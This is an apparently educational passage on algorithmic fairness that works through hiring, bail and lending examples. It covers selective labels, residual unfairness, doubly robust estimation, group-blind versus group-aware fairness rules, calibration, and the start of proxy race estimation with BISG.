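Often an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a court date only if a judge releases them on bail. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where banks don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. A test on these data measures a model's errors only for people who received a favorable decision in the past.

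Other outcomes arrive late. The research data on COMPAS record whether a defendant was arrested again within two years, so a full check of this year's scores has to wait two years. Checking early can mislead. If a lender has only recently begun lending to one group, that group's loans have had less time to default, so the group will look safer than it is. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age. An employer could use an early sign, such as a three-month review, but that may not measure the outcome the employer cares about.

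Some outcomes are never observed, such as crimes that don't lead to an arrest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses rearrest as the label in 25,918 US felony cases and has to simulate true offending. Waiting longer or releasing more defendants wouldn't reveal true offending, so the remaining options are to find a better substitute for it or to model the errors, as with biased labels.

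### What the employer can still measure

Suppose the employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. In group 1 it hired 560 people, 480 of them good workers, and rejected 440. In group 2 it hired 370 people, 280 of them good workers, and rejected 630. Any number of the rejected people, from none to all, might have been good workers.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 56% | 37% |
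| Selected people who are good | 85.7% | 75.7% |
| Good workers among the rejected | 0 to 440 | 0 to 630 |
| Base rate | 48% to 92% | 28% to 91% |
| True positive rate | 52% to 100% | 31% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 15% to 100% | 13% to 100% |

The lowest possible true positive rate in group 1 is 480/(480 + 440), or 52%, and in group 2 it is 280/(280 + 630), or 31%. Group 1's rate could therefore be anywhere from 69 percentage points higher than group 2's to 48 points lower. The employer can still enforce demographic parity and check predictive parity, but for equal opportunity it needs an assumption or new data.

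Equal opportunity can't be measured on the hired people alone. The employer accepted all of them, so the true positive rate among them is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero, however unfair the rule.

A weak assumption narrows the range. If the employer trusts its score enough to believe that at most half of the rejected people in each group would have done well, the lowest possible rates rise to 69% and 47%. The employer still can't tell which group is worse off. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If past decision-makers knew things that the data don't record, the data give only a range for the best achievable trade-off. The data determine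 that trade-off exactly if they explain the past decisions well enough and everyone had some chance of being accepted.

### Fair on past hires, unfair to applicants

An employer with a new model will usually test it on people its recruiters hired earlier. Suppose 500 good workers from each group applied in the past, and the recruiters were stricter with group 2. In each group, the new model would give 200 of these workers a high score and 300 a modest one.

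| Good workers who applied | In each group | Hired from group 1 | Hired from group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Modest score | 300 | 200 | 50 |

If the model accepts only high scores, it selects 40% of the good workers in both groups. But among past hires, it selects 200 of the 400 good workers in group 1 (50%) and 200 of the 250 in group 2 (80%), so it seems to favour group 2. To equalize these rates, the employer lowers group 1's threshold until the model also selects 60% of that group's good workers with modest scores. The true positive rate among past hires is then 80% in both groups, but among all applicants it is 76% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The correction has created a 36-point gap against group 2, which the recruiters had already treated more harshly.

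Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the gap that remains in the whole population residual unfairness. For a model that satisfies equal opportunity on the selected sample, it equals

Δ₁ − Δ₂,

where Δ is a group's true positive rate in the population minus its rate in the sample. Here that is −4 − (−40), or 36 points.

Kallus and Zhou trace the gap to a "disparate benefit of the doubt". Recruiters gave people with modest scores a chance if they came from group 1 but mostly hired clearly outstanding candidates from group 2. A model therefore recognises the good workers hired from group 2 more easily than the group's good workers who were not hired. Kallus and Zhou prove that if this distortion is larger for group 2 across a range of thresholds, every equal opportunity adjustment with thresholds in that range will disadvantage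 group 2.

They also tested the idea on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Across the city, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people, 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates are less certain than the figure for people who were stopped, because they assume that people of the same race in the same precinct had similar features whether or not police stopped them.

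Selection can also bias a model in the opposite direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) describes "bias reversal", in which a model trained on the results of biased decisions favours the group those decisions harmed. Suppose recruiters demanded more of group 2 in interviews, and the files don't record what they saw. The people they hired from group 2 would then do better than expected from their files, and a model trained on these hires could overrate other applicants from group 2. The employer therefore can't assume it knows which group the error favours.

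### Using the records of rejected people

If the employer kept the applications of the people it rejected, it can try to correct for the selection by weighting the people it hired. Recruiters hired two thirds of the modest-scoring applicants in group 1 and one sixth of those in group 2, so the employer counts each such hire 1.5 times in group 1 and six times in group 2. The 50 good workers hired from group 2 with modest scores then count as 300, and the original model's estimated true positive rate is 40% in both groups, which is correct.

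This weighting, which Kallus and Zhou recommend, assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Among applicants with the same recorded features and group, the recruiters' choices must be unrelated to how well people would have done. That is plausible if recruiters read only the file, but much less so if they also held interviews. The method also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired (overlap), because no weight can make up for a kind of applicant that recruiters always rejected.

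Weighting goes wrong if the employer misjudges the chances of being hired. The alternative is to predict how each rejected person would have performed, which goes wrong if the predictions are poor. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. Its estimate for each applicant is

m(x) + (D / e(x)) × (Y − m(x)),

where m(x) is the predicted chance that a person with features x does well, e(x) is the chance that recruiters hired such a person, D is 1 for people they hired and 0 for everyone else, and Y is the recorded performance. For rejected people the last part is zero, so only the prediction counts.

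Suppose group 2 had 600 applicants with modest scores, and recruiters hired 100, of whom 50 did well. A poor model gives every applicant a 40% chance of doing well, which predicts 240 good workers. But among those hired, ten more people did well than the model predicted. Because one in six applicants was hired, the formula counts each of these ten six times, which adds 60 and gives the correct total of 300. If instead the predictions are right and the estimated hiring chances are wrong, the corrections average out to zero, so only one of the two models has to be right. To estimate the true positive rate, the employer adds up the corrected predictions for the people the new model selects and divides by the total for everyone.

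In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) use this method for a related problem, where everyone has an outcome but the decision may have changed it. They studied over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. An investigation can prevent a new report, so a model trained on the raw records may rate a family as low-risk when the investigation lowered the risk. The researchers therefore predicted whether a family would be reported again without an investigation.

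The ordinary model looked better on the raw outcomes, but the paper's model looked better on the doubly robust estimates. Social workers' later decisions support the doubly robust result. If each model flagged half of all calls, the ordinary model would miss nearly half of the children whom the agency later placed outside the home, while the paper's model would miss 27%. The raw outcomes also made the paper's model look badly calibrated by race, because Black families were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded risk.

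Coston and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Nobody can test this from the data. The assumption may be reasonable for a hotline with more than 1,000 recorded features per call, but it is less reasonable for an employer that has a CV and no record of the interview.

Later work extends the method. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) uses doubly robust estimates in the linear program for equalized odds, so that post-processing equalizes error rates for the outcomes people would have had without the intervention. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with selective labels when the population has also changed and nobody in the new population has an outcome yet. An employer would face this problem if it opened an office in another city, or if its latest applicants differed from those it rated. Its method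 lets a developer estimate a model's performance for each group before using the model.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes decision-makers clearly knew more than the records show. For such cases, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It makes use of the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others.

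Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had been used to detain them. The researcher then compares how many of the remaining 70 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 70 did. The comparison is valid only if the judges had similar cases, as they would under random assignment. The method also can't evaluate a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. Kallus and Zhou note that the 2017 work did not examine whether the resulting rules were fair.

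*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes the idea more rigorous by treating the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets released but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on current rules of thumb for evaluation and developing efficient estimates, which they demonstrated in criminal justice.

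Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the idea to fairness in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), using 595,186 New York City bail cases and 268 judges. For each judge and race, they plotted the share of defendants released against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where a "supremely lenient" judge would reveal everyone's outcome. They estimated that if everyone were released, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again. The same method estimates how these outcomes relate to a model's recommendations. Combining that estimate with the two rates gives the model's error rates for each race.

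They found that a model that never received race as an input would release white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate that used only released defendants was 1.2 points lower. The selection problem, though serious in theory, made little difference here, perhaps because New York judges released 73% of defendants. An employer that hires one applicant in ten is missing far more outcomes and would have to extend the trend much further beyond its most lenient recruiter.

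The same economists later built fairer models in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). An ordinary model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. To remove this gap, they estimated how much each input, such as a prior felony conviction, differed by race among people with the same potential, and subtracted that difference. The new model had no gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which by itself did little to reduce the gap. The method needs the defendant's race at decision time to adjust the inputs.

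All of this assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges, some of whom released 85% of defendants or more, and that judges affect misconduct only through their release decisions.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. If every recruiter rejects a certain kind of applicant, for example, the employer could label such applicants as unsuitable. But recruiters who share a prejudice are also consistent, so this works only if the employer has some other reason to trust their judgment.

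### Selecting some people at random

The most direct remedy is to hire some of the people the model would reject. Suppose the employer hires one in ten of them at random, 44 people from group 1 and 63 from group 2. If 12 in each group turn out to be good workers, then about 120 of the rejected people in each group would have done well. The estimated true positive rates are then 80% for group 1 and 70% for group 2.

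The estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 73% to 89% for group 1 and 61% to 83% for group 2. These ranges are much narrower than those without new data, but they overlap, so the employer still couldn't be sure that a gap exists. The employer would also have hired 83 people who didn't do well.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) argues that some exploration of this kind is necessary for learning as well as for auditing. In a simulation based on US credit scores, a new bank made money if at least 70% of its loans were repaid. It first lent only to people with scores above a cutoff, then trained a model on the results. If the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Retraining may not help either. If a model makes no mistakes on the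 people it accepts, it gets no signal to change, so a rule that starts too strict can stay too strict forever.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can learn the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of being accepted. The decision-maker then weights each accepted applicant's outcome by the inverse of that chance. The chance can be small, and the selection need not be random. Accepting every nth applicant below the cutoff could also work. But if a kind of applicant is very rarely accepted, each outcome from that group gets a huge weight and the estimates become unstable.

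The ethical objections to exploration depend on the decision. Full randomization in bail would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip", which Kilbertus and colleagues consider unacceptable. Even limited exploration could put a victim at risk, and a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never got the loan. Randomization is less objectionable if the decision-maker always accepts people with good predictions and randomizes only among the rest, because nobody who would otherwise have been accepted is rejected, as long as there are enough places. Not exploring also does harm, since capable people in a group that recruiters underrate never get to show what they can do.

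Valdrighi and colleagues combine exploration with predicted labels for the people a system rejects. They show that the resulting error depends on how often the system rejects each group. If the predictions overstate the share of good workers among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, the employer in the example will overstate the base rate by 4.4 points in group 1 but by 6.3 in group 2, because it rejects more of group 2. Their algorithm is therefore designed to improve its predictions and to accept more of the people it has little information about.

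In simulated lending, three fairness methods that used data only on accepted borrowers left true gaps in equal opportunity of 30 to 41 percentage points, about as large as the gap left by a method that ignored fairness. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points but earned the lender 61% less than the method that only maximized profit. A version that rejected the least promising applicants outright and randomized among the others had a gap of 5 points and earned 48% less.

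## What is lost when group membership is unknown at decision time?

An employer may know the sex and ethnicity of everyone in its old records but not of the next applicant. It can then use group membership to train or tune a model, but the model has to decide from the other features alone. (An employer whose old records also lack group membership has a harder problem.)

### The best rule with and without group membership

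*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the most accurate rule for both cases. The derivation for demographic parity is short. As before, r(x) is the chance that someone with features x has a good rating, and t is the threshold the employer would use without a fairness requirement. Let g(x) be the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1, p be group 1's share of all applicants, and f(x) be the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no).

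If a correct yes is worth 1 − t and a wrong yes is worth −t, selecting someone with features x is worth r(x)(1 − t) − (1 − r(x))t = r(x) − t on average. Without a fairness requirement, the employer maximizes the average of f(X)(r(X) − t), so it selects everyone whose r(x) is above t.

The gap in selection rates is also an average over all applicants. Someone with features x belongs to group 1 with probability g(x) and to group 2 with probability 1 − g(x), so

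gap = E[f(X) × (g(X)/p − (1 − g(X))/(1 − p))] = E[f(X) × (g(X) − p)] / (p(1 − p)).

To trade accuracy against fairness, the employer subtracts a multiple of the gap from the value of its decisions. With the constant p(1 − p) absorbed into the multiplier λ, it maximizes

E[f(X) × (r(X) − t − λ(g(X) − p))].

Each person adds to this average separately, so the best decision is yes whenever that person's term is positive, which means

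r(x) > t + λ(g(x) − p).

The threshold rises for people whose features suggest group 1 and falls for people whose features suggest group 2. The employer increases λ until the gap is small enough.

If the employer knows each applicant's group, g(x) is always 1 or 0. The threshold is then t + λ(1 − p) for everyone in group 1 and t − λp for everyone in group 2, which is the usual rule of one threshold per group. The smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants and λ is 0.4, group 1's threshold rises by 8 percentage points and group 2's falls by 32.

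For example, suppose the employer's score takes only four values and is accurate for both groups, and its usual threshold is 50%. Suppose 80% of applicants in group 1 and 20% in group 2 list a certain hobby. Among people with the same score, the hobby is unrelated to performance. With λ = 0.4 and 1,000 applicants from each group, the blind rule works as follows.

| Chance of a good rating | Lists the hobby | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Chance of being in group 1 | Threshold | Decision |
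|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 400 | 40 | 91% | 66% | Yes |
| 80% | No | 100 | 160 | 38% | 45% | Yes |
| 60% | Yes | 160 | 20 | 89% | 66% | No |
| 60% | No | 40 | 80 | 33% | 43% | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | 80 | 40 | 67% | 57% | No |
| 40% | No | 20 | 160 | 11% | 34% | Yes |
| 20% | Yes | 160 | 100 | 62% | 55% | No |
| 20% | No | 40 | 400 | 9% | 34% | No |

The rule rejects people who list the hobby and have a 60% chance of a good rating, but accepts people who don't list it and have a 40% chance. Those it rejects include 20 members of group 2 whom the usual threshold would have selected, and those it newly accepts include 20 members of group 1.

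With the same λ, an employer that knew each applicant's group would use thresholds of 70% and 30% and select exactly 500 people from each. The blind rule still leaves a 12-point gap, and closing it would require a large sacrifice.

| Rule | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Expected errors among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50% | 700 | 300 | 520 |
| Group-aware, 12-point gap | 560 | 440 | 576 |
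| Group-blind, 12-point gap | 560 | 440 | 592 |
| Group-aware, no gap | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| Group-blind, no gap | 427 | 427 | 680 |
| Group-blind, no gap, hobby deleted | 267 | 267 | 920 |

To equalize selection rates, the blind rule must also randomly reject a third of the people who list the hobby and have an 80% chance of a good rating. If the employer deletes the hobby from the data, the rule can only infer group membership from the score. It then makes 920 errors, only slightly fewer than the 1,000 expected from a coin toss. The hobby doesn't help predict performance, but it makes the blind rule much more accurate because it reveals group membership.

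Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, reach the same conclusion in general. They attribute the loss from not knowing group membership to errors in predicting it, and find that a blind rule may have no useful accuracy left under very strict fairness requirements.

### What changes for equal opportunity

Only people with a good rating count toward a true positive rate. The penalty for selecting someone is therefore weighted by r(x), the chance that they have one. The rule also needs a different group probability, g₊(x), which is the chance that someone with features x belongs to group 1 if they have a good rating. The best decision is yes when

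r(x) × (1 − λ(g₊(x) − p₊)) > t,

where p₊ is group 1's share of all the people with good ratings. Here the correction multiplies the score, whereas for demographic parity it adds to the threshold.

If group membership is known, this again gives one threshold per group. Group 1 has 600 of the employer's 1,000 well-rated people, so p₊ is 0.6. With λ = 0.4, the rule multiplies scores by 0.84 in group 1 and 1.24 in group 2, which is the same as using thresholds of about 60% and 40%.

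Estimating g₊(x) requires records with both a group and a label, so biased ratings can distort this estimate as well as the score. Estimating g(x) for demographic parity requires only the group.

Based on these formulas, the employer can train one model to predict the label and another to predict group membership, then combine their outputs. It can change λ without retraining either model. On German credit data, Menon and Williamson found this method generally competitive with one that limits unfairness during training, and more accurate at high levels of fairness.

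Later papers extend the rules to several sensitive attributes at once (*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, 2025) and to decisions with more than two possible outcomes (*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, 2026). In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) study training methods that replace the error and the gap with smoother substitutes. They show that such training can miss the best rule even when each substitute is good on its own, because the result also depends on how the two work together.

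### The case against blind parity

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that an employer that wants equal selection rates should use group membership openly. They criticise "disparate learning processes", which use the group in training but hide it from the finished model. Their argument has five steps:

1. A rule that ignores group membership selects two groups at different rates only if the groups' features differ.
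2. Training such a rule for parity can therefore narrow the gap only by changing how it uses those features. It has to favour people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.
3. If the features reveal group membership exactly, a flexible enough model can copy any group-aware rule. It then treats the groups differently even though it never receives the group as an input.
4. If the features reveal group membership only partly, some of the benefit goes to people in the advantaged group, and some people in the disadvantaged group are worse off. Features that are irrelevant to the job can also change the order of people within a group.
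5. For any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule takes the people with the highest chance of a positive outcome from each group, which means using a threshold for each group. A blind rule with the same selection rates can match its accuracy only by selecting the same people.

The last step has a simple proof. If the two rules select the same number of people from a group but not the same people, the blind rule has replaced some of the other rule's selections with people who have a lower chance of success. This explains why the rules make different numbers of errors in the employer's example, 592 and 576, even though both select 560 people from group 1 and 440 from group 2.

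The theorem covers selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. But a weaker version holds for any fairness definition. The best group-aware rule can't be worse than the best blind one, because a group-aware rule can ignore the group.

Their best-known illustration uses 2,000 simulated job applicants. Women have about 5 years of work experience on average and men about 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. Women also tend to have longer hair. The researchers trained a model with a published method that uses group membership only in training, and the model nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although they would have been hired under the old practice. It also hired some men who had too little experience to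 be hired before, because they had long hair.

Features that a hiring model might realistically use can have the same effect as hair length. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a model that reaches parity by favouring applicants from fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from machine learning. A woman who works in machine learning would be worse off as a result.

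Lipton and colleagues also studied about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the half of the data kept for testing, training for parity changed the decision from yes to no for 43 students, five of whom were women.

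At the same accuracy, women's selection rate was 78.3% of men's with group thresholds, slightly higher than the 77.6% with the blind method. But the blind method could not raise this ratio any further, while group thresholds brought it almost to parity with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

The differences were larger on most of the five public datasets. At the same accuracy as the blind method, group thresholds reached roughly equal selection rates on four datasets. On the fifth, where the task is to predict high incomes, the ratio of selection rates between groups was 53% with group thresholds and 29% with the blind method. However, these results exaggerate the loss from not knowing group membership. The blind method was an approximation with no accuracy guarantee, and on credit data it lowered both accuracy and this ratio, so a better blind method might have lost less.

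A later paper, *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024), confirms the concern about ordering for predictions of numbers, such as salaries, with two groups. It proves that the best blind prediction with demographic parity relies on an estimate of group membership and generally doesn't preserve the original order. When group membership is known, the best prediction with demographic parity always preserves the order within each group.

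They also found that the best blind yes-or-no rule may reject an applicant when the employer accepts many people, but accept the same applicant when the employer accepts fewer. An employer would find that hard to explain to the applicant.

### Why an employer might still prefer a blind rule

Group thresholds may not be available. Hou and Zhang mention regulations and contracts that prevent decision makers from using sensitive attributes, and the US Supreme Court's ban on considering race in college admissions. An employer that can't use these attributes has to choose between a blind correction and no correction, even though group thresholds are superior.

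Whether an approach is legal depends on the country and the kind of decision. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that using group membership only in training resembles designing a fair test in advance, which fits the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They also accept that group thresholds can be a form of discrimination in some settings. But a model that relies heavily on proxies may be legally doubtful too.

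Privacy is another reason. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that collecting group data can be legally risky even for an audit, may cause social harm, and often leads organisations to restrict who can see the data. They also suggest tuning the model on data from volunteers, which would let applicants keep their group private. However, Menon and Williamson's blind rule estimates each applicant's group, which some applicants wanted to withhold.

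A blind rule also has a procedural advantage over group thresholds because it gives identical applications identical answers, which matters especially if applicants have to trust the process. But it can still reject a stronger applicant because of a hobby, and people who care about procedure would probably object to that too. An employer could limit the model to job-relevant features, though the example suggests that parity may then require a much larger sacrifice.

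The disagreement is partly about what counts as treating people the same. Lipton and colleagues make a strong case that blind parity still treats groups differently. Their case is weaker against someone who wants a blind rule without parity, or who accepts lower accuracy to avoid asking applicants about their group.

### Correcting a finished model without the group

The post-processing methods described earlier mostly require each applicant's group. Newer ones calculate the correction from the features.

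Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, leave the original model unchanged and train a second, usually simpler, model T to correct it:

fair score(x) = original score(x) + T(x).

For classification, the method adds the correction to the log-odds. An applicant with a 60% chance has log-odds of about 0.41. A correction of −0.5 lowers this to about −0.09, or a chance of 48%, which is below a threshold of 50%.

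Training chooses T to minimize

average change from the original scores + λ × fairness penalty.

The approach can use the penalty from almost any in-processing method that has one, so it can target demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. The employer needs group membership to calculate the penalty, and labels too if the penalty compares error rates. It can measure how much the scores have changed without either. The approach helps when only a few records include group membership, because the original model can learn from all the labelled records while the correction uses the smaller set.

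Under certain conditions, post-processing provably loses nothing compared with in-processing. Ţifrea and colleagues prove that, for generalized linear models such as linear and logistic regression, the two training objectives differ only by a constant and so have the same solutions. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental, with the two approaches showing similar trade-offs between fairness and error. The theorem does not guarantee a particular gap for new applicants. T is also a function of the features, so it can favour proxies and reorder people just as in-processing can.

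Like other post-processing, FRAPPÉ works on a bought model, but the employer also has to supply each applicant's features at decision time.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose an even simpler method for a model that takes the group as an input. It runs the model twice for each applicant, once for each group, and averages the results:

new score(x) = ½ × (f(x, group 1) + f(x, group 2)).

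If an applicant would score 70% as a member of group 1 and 50% as a member of group 2, the new score is 60% whatever their actual group. The method requires no training and no knowledge of the applicant's group. It changes each original score by half the difference between the two scores, so the changes are small when the model depends little on the group.

CAFP removes only the direct influence of the group. The paper proves that the new scores satisfy demographic parity if the features are independent of group membership, but features rarely are. In the employer's example, neither the score nor the hobby is independent of the group. The accurate score is also the same for both groups, so CAFP would change nothing and the selection rates would stay at 70% and 30%.

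The paper also states a bound for equalized odds, but it can't be true in general. The bound limits the remaining gap to at most half the average difference between the model's two results, calculated separately for people with each label. If a model ignores the group, its two results are always equal, so the bound is zero. But in the example, well-rated people have an average score of 69% in group 1 and 54% in group 2, a gap of 15 percentage points. The bound appears to need the same independence assumption as the result on demographic parity, so an employer shouldn't use it to certify that a model is fair.

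In tests on three datasets with three types of model, CAFP reduced the difference in selection rates by up to 38% and the average difference in error rates by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the original. This is useful for a method that takes so little compute, but more than half of each difference remained even in the best cases.

### Blind rules with stronger guarantees

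*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) builds directly on the optimal blind rule by adding a "fairness risk" to the expected cost of each decision. The resulting rule is optimal if the underlying predictions are, but in practice the employer has to estimate them. Hou and Zhang explain that the method's fairness guarantee depends on how well calibrated the pretrained model is across many subgroups, a property called multicalibration.

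Hou and Zhang offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on accurate models or very large samples:

P(gap ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the method has at least a 90% chance of producing a rule with a gap of no more than 5 percentage points. It works with any existing model, in both the group-aware and the blind case, and makes no assumption about how features are distributed. An inaccurate model can make the rule less accurate, but the fairness guarantee still holds. Previous blind methods guaranteed the chosen limit only as the number of records grew without bound.

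The guarantee assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the labelled records, so it can fail if a recruitment campaign attracts different people. For equal opportunity, the guarantee limits the gap measured with the recorded labels, which may differ from the true gap if supervisors were biased.

An employer may want to change as few of the original model's decisions as possible, for example because people already rely on them. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) tries to do this. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) deals with numerical predictions and fits its correction on records without labels. According to that paper, theory is much less developed for the blind case than for the group-aware one.

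### Does predictive parity come for free?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity usually require an explicit correction, but predictive parity may not. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) argue that ordinary training, with no fairness requirement, tends to achieve the version of predictive parity that applies to scores rather than decisions.

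Intuitively, a violation leaves room for improvement. If a score of 70% meant a 75% chance in group 1 and a 60% chance in group 2, a model that could tell the groups apart would make smaller errors by changing the scores to 75% and 60%. So a model that is close to the best possible can't have large violations.

Let L(f) be the average loss of a score f, and L* the loss of the ideal score, which uses both the features and the group. For squared error, the bound is

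calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(L(f) − L*).

The calibration gap is the average difference between a person's score and the actual chance of the outcome for people in their group with that score. If the excess loss, L(f) − L*, is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. The same bound applies to the average violation of predictive parity.

For a single group a, the bound is

2 × √((L(f) − L*) / P(A = a)),

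which is looser for small groups. With the same excess loss of 0.0001, it is 2.8 points for a group that makes up half the population and 6.3 points for one that makes up 10%.

The theorem applies even if the model never receives the group, but the excess loss may then be large. Suppose that people with the same features have a 70% chance of success in group 1 and a 50% chance in group 2. If the features don't reveal the group and the groups are equally common, the best score that ignores the group is 60%, which is 10 points too low for group 1 and 10 points too high for group 2. More data would not reduce this error. The excess loss is 0.01, and the bound allows a gap of 40 points, so it is correct but uninformative here. Leaving out the group adds little loss only if the features reveal the group well, or if the group makes no difference to the outcome once the features are known.

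Liu and colleagues found that ordinary models were fairly close to calibrated on census income data and Broward County defendant records, even when the models didn't use group membership. They also proved that when base rates differ, a score with small excess loss generally violates demographic parity and equalized odds. They therefore think people should accept calibration as a fairness standard only if they are comfortable with ordinary machine learning in that setting.

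### How much group data predictive parity needs in practice

Hsu and colleagues tested this more widely. They compared over 20 methods in almost 400 variations on ten datasets, using neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured the calibration error of the worst-off group, so good results for a large group could not hide poor ones for a small group.

They sorted the methods by four levels of access to group data: none, only in the validation data used for tuning, in the training data too, and at decision time as well.

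The table gives the number of datasets on which the best method at each level of group data did better than every method that used less. The count for the level with no group data is always ten because no method uses less.

| Where group data is available | XGBoost: datasets out of 10 | XGBoost: most frequent best method | Neural networks: datasets out of 10 | Neural networks: most frequent best method |
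|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | Ordinary tuning for accuracy | 10 | Multicalibration |
| Validation | 7 | Group-robust calibrator | 1 | Group-robust calibrator |
| Training and validation | 3 | Group-robust training | 7 | Group-robust training |
| Training, validation and decision time | 7 | Group as a feature | 8 | Group as a feature |

Methods that used no group data did not consistently beat ordinary tuning for accuracy. Standard calibration adjusts scores for the population as a whole, so it may help the largest group most and leave the worst-off group's scores almost as inaccurate as before. Hsu and colleagues conclude that developers probably need at least some group data to reliably achieve predictive parity.

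But the system didn't always need the group at decision time. Group-robust training adds a penalty for the calibration error of whichever group currently has the largest error:

prediction loss + γ × calibration loss of the worst-off group,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. The finished model uses only the features. For neural networks, having group data in training as well as validation improved the result on seven datasets. The robust method was less reliable on small datasets, perhaps because they contained too little information.

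Validation data were more useful for XGBoost. The group-robust calibrator learns a single correction for everyone, giving more weight to the group whose scores are least accurate. An employer needs only the original score to apply it.

The counts show how often more group data helped but not by how much. The number of methods also differed between levels. For XGBoost, the researchers tried ten methods without group data but only one that used it in both training and validation, so the count of three may underestimate what is possible at that level. The choice of model also mattered, since XGBoost without a fairness correction often had better accuracy and a lower worst-group calibration error than neural networks with one.

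These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a small gap only when the excess loss is small. Hsu and colleagues suggest that features often reveal too little about the group, and that common training methods depart from the theory's simple error minimization by including regularization, which limits a model's complexity. They also measured the worst-off group, which is often the smallest, and the theorem's bound is weakest for small groups. An employer that wants predictive parity can therefore start with an ordinary model, but to check whether the scores are accurate for both groups, it needs some people whose group and outcome it knows.

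## What can be done when group membership was never recorded?

Some employers have years of performance ratings but no record of anyone's race or sex. They can't compare the groups or train a group-blind rule, because even that needs group membership in the old records. They can estimate people's groups from other information, ask some of the people or have someone else ask, or use a training method that needs no groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for this problem, also lists individual fairness, which compares similar people instead of groups.

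### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how the people with each surname divide among racial groups with figures on where the members of each group live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r as

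P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

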